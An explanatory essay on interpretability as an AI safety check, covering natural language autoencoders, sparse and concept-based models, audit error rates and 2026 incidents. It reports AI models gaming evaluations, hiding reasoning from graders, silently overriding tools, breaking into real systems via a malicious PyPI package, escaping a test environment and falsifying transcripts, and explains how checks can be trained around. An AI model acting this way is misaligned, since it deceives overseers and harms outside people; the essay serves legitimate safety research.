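One of them helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before Claude replied, and before anything in the prompt obviously suggested it. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Because they could check the idea against the data, not every sentence of the descriptions had to be true.

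Many of the statements in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of statements about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of statements about particular people or things and 24% of statements about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a statement more if it recurs at several tokens.

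The training rewards reconstruction, and a false description can be enough for that. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this with Qwen2.5-7B. Its experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another that had first practised on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false:

| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variation rebuilt after training | 70% | 68% |
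| Plausible statements before joint training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The reconstruction scores are almost the same, although more than 99% of the second autoencoder's statements were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token still rebuilt 67% of the variation. These autoencoders were small and far less accurate than Anthropic's, so the error rates may not carry over. But Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6 rebuilt only 61%, less than either of these, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean the text is truer.

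All of these figures come from comparing descriptions with the text the model was reading. Nobody can check a statement such as "the model suspects a trick" this way, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by editing them. In a description of Claude planning a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. This shows that part of the description captured something that influenced the output, but not that the rest of the description was right.

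### Whose knowledge is it?

A describing model is itself a language model, so its description of an activation may include facts from its own training that the activation doesn't contain. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of this kind. The describing model was asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and was given another model's activations from processing the country's name. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method averaged 64%, the same as a copy of Llama given the original text instead of the activations. Good scores on these questions therefore can't show that either method reveals anything about the model's internals.

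So they invented people, with made-up countries and favourite foods, and trained only the model under study on them. Neither method answered any question about these people correctly. They then invented a larger set of people and trained only the describing model on them. The method that had done better on the earlier questions now got 27% right on average, and the other got 37%. Both figures are slightly higher than when both models had learned the facts (24% and 35%). With up to ten possible answers to each question, guessing would be right at least a tenth of the time. The correct answers beyond those expected from guessing had to come from the describing model, because the model under study had never learned the facts.

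In later work on natural language autoencoders, the describing models start as copies of the model under study, so both contain much the same knowledge. This makes invented knowledge less likely but harder to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a description could contain inferences that go beyond the activation. They see an advantage in not asking the describing model a question, because a question can hint at a plausible answer. When they trained their models to answer questions instead, simple rewording changed the scores by as much as 10%.

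### A thousand false hypotheses

Automation makes the doubt about just-so stories more serious because it makes hypotheses very easy to generate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 false hypotheses and 20 true ones. If the test wrongly passes 5% of the false ones, about 50 will pass. If 16 of the true ones also pass, only 16 of the 66 passing hypotheses, or 24%, are true. A report that listed those 66 without mentioning the hypotheses that failed would look like a great success.

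The same thing can happen with a single neuron. If each false description has a 5% chance of passing, an agent that tries 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95^20). Revising a description after a failed experiment is good practice, but an agent that stops as soon as one passes will often accept a false description.

Researchers can retest the hypotheses that passed on data the agent hasn't seen. If the two tests are independent, only 2 or 3 of the 50 false hypotheses should pass both. Researchers can also set a threshold in advance and correct it for the number of attempts, as in the dead salmon study, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.005%. This correction requires a record of every attempt, including those the agent abandoned.

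Neither remedy works if the test has a systematic fault, such as using only text without "2001". Researchers can reveal such faults by mixing in descriptions they know are wrong, for example 200 that are slightly too broad. If 60 of these pass, the test misses 30% of errors of that kind, whatever its nominal error rate.

Researchers can also plant a fault in the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data.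 The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented biases.

Agents with the autoencoder sometimes won without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the response that mentioned known reward-model biases.

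The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real audit. Earlier work had shown which layer to examine, whereas someone looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know which to choose. Reward models never appeared in the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer, although particular biases did. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They tuned the rules on 22 reports they had graded by hand, then used the same rules for all runs.

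The amount of text the autoencoder produces limits how widely anyone can apply it. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer produces half a million tokens, much of it false in its details. Researchers would probably need another model to read it.

### Training with mostly zero weights

The other way to save labour is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to examine.

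They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

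The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value. A person can follow every step, which is rarely possible with an attribution graph.

Another circuit led to a surprising prediction. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15:

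| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat, which is wrong |

If this explanation is right, making a nested list longer should fool the model. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even when they used the whole model instead of just the circuit. Longer lists also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation fitted only to the original examples probably would not have predicted that.

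Not all the circuits have passed such a test. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match what the model computes. The search for a small circuit selects parts that can do the task when everything else is frozen, and the intact model may do it differently. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit badly harms performance, so its parts do matter. But they agree that freezing parts at their average values is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

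Automated explanation may work well on sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated pipeline to explain single weights, with the ordinary model Pythia-70m as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed the paper's checks, which was not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Even in these small models, each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time. Making a model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both its ability and its interpretability,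 but it doesn't remove the need for extra compute.

They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They hope to do the same for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, in a leading model, because explaining everything such a model does would take too many resources.

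### A model with named concepts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build explanation into a model that requires far fewer resources. A team at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that fills in blocks of masked tokens instead of always predicting the next token. Just before the output, the activations pass through a concept module, which contains about 4% of the model's weights.

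To train the module, they needed text with labelled concepts. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens. The module also has concepts without labels, for information that the list doesn't cover, and a remainder for whatever is left. Since it simply adds these together, the score for any output token splits exactly:

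logit = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Suppose the logit of "Austin" is 6, with 3 from a concept for US states, 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the remainder. Removing the states concept at that point lowers the logit to exactly 3. An SAE cannot guarantee this, because it only approximates a model's activations.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. The module made the models slightly worse, and the gap didn't grow with scale. This is good evidence because the models were otherwise of the same kind. Steerling also came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, but this comparison is less controlled because those models differ from it in many other ways.

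They also report that all their interpretability metrics improved with compute, so that a larger model "does not become harder to understand as it scales". That would be a direct answer to the doubt about scale, provided that the metrics measure faithfulness. Each of them leaves an important question open:

| What improved with compute | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| The model predicts labelled concepts more accurately | Does the concept carry only what its label describes? |
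| It separates labelled from unlabelled concepts more cleanly | Does either kind match a step in the model's computation? |
| More of its prediction passes through concepts, and less through the remainder | Are the names of those concepts right? |
| Its concepts align better with human labels | Does changing a concept have the effect its name suggests? |

The third metric comes closest to faithfulness, because it measures how much of the output the concepts account for. The first mostly measures agreement with the labelling model. A concept named "cooking" might have a perfect accuracy score and still be slightly stronger on recipes than on restaurant reviews. The model could use that difference to tell them apart, although the name doesn't convey it. Madsen and colleagues also built interpretability into the training objective, and larger models usually get better at whatever they train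 on. So the metrics might improve with size even if the rest of the model became harder to understand.

The exact sum covers only the last step. It shows how much the states concept added to "Austin" but not why that concept was active, which depends on all the earlier transformer layers. If one of those layers had encoded a doctor as male by default, for example, the module would show only that a "male" concept influenced the translation. The earlier layers are no easier to interpret than those of any other model, which is probably why Steerling is so much more efficient than a weight-sparse transformer.

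Researchers could test the concepts more directly by predicting how changing one will affect the model on unfamiliar text, then making the change. They could compare its effect with that of an equally large change to an unrelated concept. Running this test on models of every size in the study would show whether faithfulness also improves with compute.

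## What a partial explanation is worth as a safety check

Nobody can fully explain a large model, but a safety check doesn't need a full explanation. According to the filter argument, a partial explanation is worth having if it sometimes reveals a fault that doesn't show in the model's outputs. Similarly, an airport scanner is useful if it sometimes shows a weapon that a passenger didn't declare, even if the rest of the suitcase is unclear.

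*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI system will do is to run it, so interpreting its circuits is unlikely to provide a reliable safety plan. A commenter agreed that detailed predictions were out of reach, but thought that a few facts about a system's internals could support important rough ones. Nobody can predict every move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that seems to check whether a model is still in a test environment. If they changed the result and the model started trying to scam people, they would have learned something vital while understanding little else about the model. The commenter called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but researchers did something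 similar with a Claude model in 2025.

### Finding a fault and finding none

Suppose that 1% of models have a dangerous flaw. A check of their internals catches 70% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, but they show how the argument works. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 70 | 30 |
| Sound models | 495 | 9,405 |
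| Share that are flawed | 12% | 0.3% |

An alarm therefore raises the risk from 1% to about 12%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.3%. The general rule is:

odds of a flaw after the result = odds before × (chance of this result if the model is flawed ÷ chance if it is sound)

The ratio in brackets is 0.70 ÷ 0.05, or 14, for an alarm and 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about a third, for a clean result. An alarm therefore raises suspicion much more than a clean result lowers it.

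If the explanations are plausible but unfounded, the check flags flawed and sound models at the same rate. If that rate is 5%, it flags 5 of the 100 flawed models and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 1% of the flagged models are flawed, the same share as before the check. A flag is then no evidence that a model is flawed, however convincing the explanation that comes with it. The filter argument allows explanations to be incomplete, and even wrong quite often, but it depends on their error rates.

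Researchers can also follow up an alarm, which they can't do with a clean result. When descriptions of Claude's activations kept mentioning Russian, for example, they looked for faulty training data and found it. A clean result is also evidence only against the kinds of flaw that the check can detect, and nobody has a complete list of those that exist. Barez and colleagues include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks that interpretability brings to AI safety.

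A clean result could be strong evidence if the check rarely missed a flaw. To lower the risk that a model is flawed from 1% to about 1 in 10,000, the check would have to catch about 99% of flawed models. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* otherwise defended partial explanations but was pessimistic about using them this way. This participant thought that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would require something like 99.9% coverage.

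The value of a check also depends on what other checks miss. Suppose a developer adds a second check with the same error rates. If the two make their mistakes independently, a clean result from both lowers the risk to about 0.1%, and an alarm from both raises it to about 66%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. A check of a model's internals is therefore most useful if it catches flaws that reading the model's answers would miss.

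### What auditing games have measured

Researchers can estimate how often a check finds flaws by planting some in a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

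The game showed that these tools can help people find a hidden fault in a working language model. But a few teams and one model are too small a sample for a reliable detection rate, and a team that succeeds with several tools may not have needed all of them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used agents to audit the model that put chocolate in recipes. These audits do give a success rate, because the agents could repeat them many times. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the underlying cause in 12% of runs. Agents that could only talk to the model or use an SAE almost never did.

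That is a clear advantage over the other tools, but the rate is low for a safety check. With 12% detection and 5% false alarms, an alarm would raise the estimated risk from 1% to only 2.4%, and a clean result would lower it to 0.93%. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoder, because an agent had to identify the cause of the fault to succeed, and it might notice more often that something was wrong.

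A developer could also run the agent many times. If the runs were independent, 20 of them would have a 92% chance of finding the fault at least once. But if each run had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of sound models would also get at least one false alarm in 20 runs. The extra runs help only if someone can check each alarm quickly, for instance by searching the training data for what it suggests.

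The 5% here is still an assumption, because a benchmark with one flawed model can't measure false alarms. To measure them, researchers would have to mix in sound models without telling the agents which were which, since an agent that expects to find a fault may well report one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They could not directly observe whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they compared cases in which that belief was more or less likely. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The descriptions were therefore not just noise. But activations also carry information about the text itself, so a description could mention a test because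 the text looks like one, even if Claude had not recognized it as a test.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Smith gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The detection rate for planted faults is a fair estimate of the rate for natural ones only if the two look alike inside the model, and researchers can't check this until they have found some natural ones.

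### Checking models before release

The clearest practical success came before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misbehaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model took the tests again. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and SAEs worked no better. They knew very little about how the model recognised a test, as Smith points out, but what they knew was enough to show that the 0% was misleading.

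Smith also mentions the main difficulty with such experiments, which is that changing a model's activations can make it behave badly for other reasons. Researchers therefore have to show that the misbehaviour returned because the model no longer recognised the test. One control would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. If those also raised the rate to 8%, the result would not be evidence about evaluation awareness.

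Anthropic used its autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder describes one case from the audit in which a manipulated code tool gave the model the answer 492. The model had correctly worked out 491 itself, and it gave that answer without mentioning the discrepancy. Someone who read only the reply would have seen a right answer and assumed it came from the tool. The fault was harmless here, but a model that silently overrides its tools could do damage when its own calculation is wrong.

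The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced more worrying findings. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader but left this out of its written notes. The model also seemed to recognise tests even more often than Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

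Faults like these would not show up in a model's outputs. But a feature labelled "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about concealment or considers whether someone else is hiding something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the same audit, the model reasoned about grading without writing it down, but the autoencoders they used to find this often get details wrong. Such evidence is a good reason to investigate a model further, but by itself it doesn't prove what the model intended.

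### Investigating what went wrong

Researchers also use interpretability after an incident to find out why a model misbehaved. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. Anthropic largely accepted this explanation in July, but later said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own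 statements.

The evidence that changed Anthropic's view came mostly from experiments on the model's behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only about 1% of them that way. They also reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the incident, this raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before.

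Interpretability played a smaller part. The investigators used natural language autoencoders and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. They counted it as meaningful evidence when both tools pointed to the same concept. The results only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements sometimes differed from its internal state or expressed more confidence than it had. The investigators most trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those.

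The same incident shows why a better tool might be useful. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to also treat the situation as not real. A monitor that reads activations might not make the same mistake, though Anthropic has not shown that one would have caught this case.

The incident also shows that a clean audit can be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic's auditing before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment and had no permitted solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved again in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, taking unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations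 in 9 of 43 runs.

In another major incident of 2026, investigators seem not to have used interpretability. In July, AI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in the 91-page report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts but could not run the main model involved. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

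Henry sees this as a reason to look inside models, since the agents were trying to edit the evidence that investigators relied on. That is a fair point, but the incident also supports simpler checks. OpenAI said its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

Amodei's essay sets a much larger goal, which is for developers to be able to give a model a "brain scan" that is very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He thinks talking to a model can't do this, because a deceptive model would hide its deceptiveness.

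In his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more confident about a longer timeline, and said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. The 2027 goal reflected his view that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also thought partial progress would help, because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems.

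The evidence published in 2026 falls well short of the goal of reliably detecting most problems. The success rate on one planted fault was only 12%, and the best evidence about the PyPI incident came from other methods. The tools have found real faults that were not visible in outputs, as Amodei hoped, but nobody has published error rates that would let a developer rely on a scan that finds no faults.

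Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. Nanda would use interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several. Several imperfect layers can catch more than one would alone, provided that they don't all fail on the same models.

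### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had changed its strategy over the previous year. Smith lists several reasons why complete reverse engineering still seems far away:

- SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing.
- When researchers switch off one part of a network, others often take over.
- Models now do much of their work over many steps and with outside tools.
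- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the leading ones.

The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then picks a task it can measure on a current model, such as removing the effect of evaluation awareness from Sonnet 4.5. It tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only if those fail. Nanda (2025) also used the Sonnet case, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods, in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

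The team's experience with SAEs was an important reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations. Smith says the team learned little from these measurements about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as the one in which SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests.

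Smith wants some ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, but argues that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks. Smith would judge ambitious work by the same standard, which is whether it helps with such tasks.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers think this standard would discourage the most important discoveries. One commenter on Smith's post asks readers to imagine Isaac Newton or Charles Darwin trying to predict the uses of mechanics or evolution before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter worries that much of the AI safety field has given up on solving its central problem and aims only for small improvements. Others reply that most progress comes from small improvements, and that enough of them could greatly reduce the risk.

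*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that practical tests are biased against understanding. Interpretability researchers have to put work into studying a model's internals, but they compete with methods that don't require it. Their work then survives only if it beats those methods, whether or not it explains the model. The post gives the example of natural language autoencoders, where nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the descriptions can invent the thoughts that people want to monitor.

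This criticism is right about what the autoencoders explain, but it understates what they can do. Although they sometimes make things up, they led researchers to a real cause of Claude's Russian replies, which the researchers confirmed in the training data. A practical test can also measure understanding. Smith suggests asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. They would struggle to do this reliably without knowing something about the cause.

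A stronger reason for ambitious work is that a check that finds no faults can be trusted only if the explanation behind it is nearly complete. Someone who understands a tenth of a model may find a fault there, but can't say much about the rest. If developers ever need strong evidence that a very capable model is not deceiving them, partial explanations are unlikely to supply it. A complete explanation may not be possible either, and if no short account of a large model exists, as Hendrycks and Hiscott believe, developers will need another source of evidence. Still, the possible need for such evidence is a reason for some researchers to keep trying, especially those who can wait many years for results.

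### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had been the best-known organisation pursuing the ambitious approach. According to the update Lindsey published on 3 December 2026, the company's interpretability team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

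As reading a model's written reasoning becomes less informative, a check on its activations could catch more that other checks miss. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey wants the team to improve, evaluate and deploy activation checks more urgently.

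Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what led it to act that way. The team has put considerable effort into the two investigations of Claude's cybersecurity incidents. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, so that developers can prevent faults instead of only finding them.

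The two companies have therefore reached similar strategies, though they emphasize different reasons. Google DeepMind's team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, while Anthropic's stresses how urgently it needs tools for current models. Fewer people at both companies are now working towards full reverse engineering, so the remaining case for interpretability as a safety measure depends more on the filter argument. That argument depends on error rates that researchers have barely begun to measure.

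### Training a model to pass the check

A check that starts with good error rates can become less reliable, usually because a developer uses it to decide how to train a model as well as to inspect it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

In the earlier example, the check flagged 70 of the 100 flawed models. Suppose the developer retrains all 70 until the check no longer flags them. In half of them, the retraining removes the flaw. In the other half, it removes only the signs that the check looks for. The developer now has 35 flawed models that have learned to pass and 30 that the check missed in the first place:

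| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 100 | 65 |
| Flawed models that the check flags | 70 | 0 |
| Risk after a clean result | 0.3% | 0.65% |

The retraining reduced the number of flawed models, but a clean result now leaves twice as much risk as before. Running the check again would add no information. A developer who still assumed a 70% detection rate would badly underestimate the remaining risk.

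Training can have this effect without the model intending it, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score. If the score depends on a probe that reads one direction, training can improve it by removing the flaw or by moving the same information to a different direction. Moving the information may take a smaller change to the weights, and training would then be likely to reach that solution first.

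The same thing can happen more slowly when nobody trains on the check directly. Suppose a training method always produces flawed models, and each has a 30% chance of passing the check. If the chances are independent, a developer who tries five versions has an 83% chance of finding at least one that passes. The developer would then release a model whose flaw the check failed to detect.

Developers can protect a check by keeping it out of training and using it sparingly when they choose between models. They can also plant new faults in models given the same training and measure again how often the check detects them. When the check finds a problem, the safest response is to look for the cause. A developer who learns that a model replies in Russian because of badly translated training data can correct the data. Training the model until the descriptions stop mentioning Russian might only teach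 it to represent Russian in a way the autoencoder can't describe.
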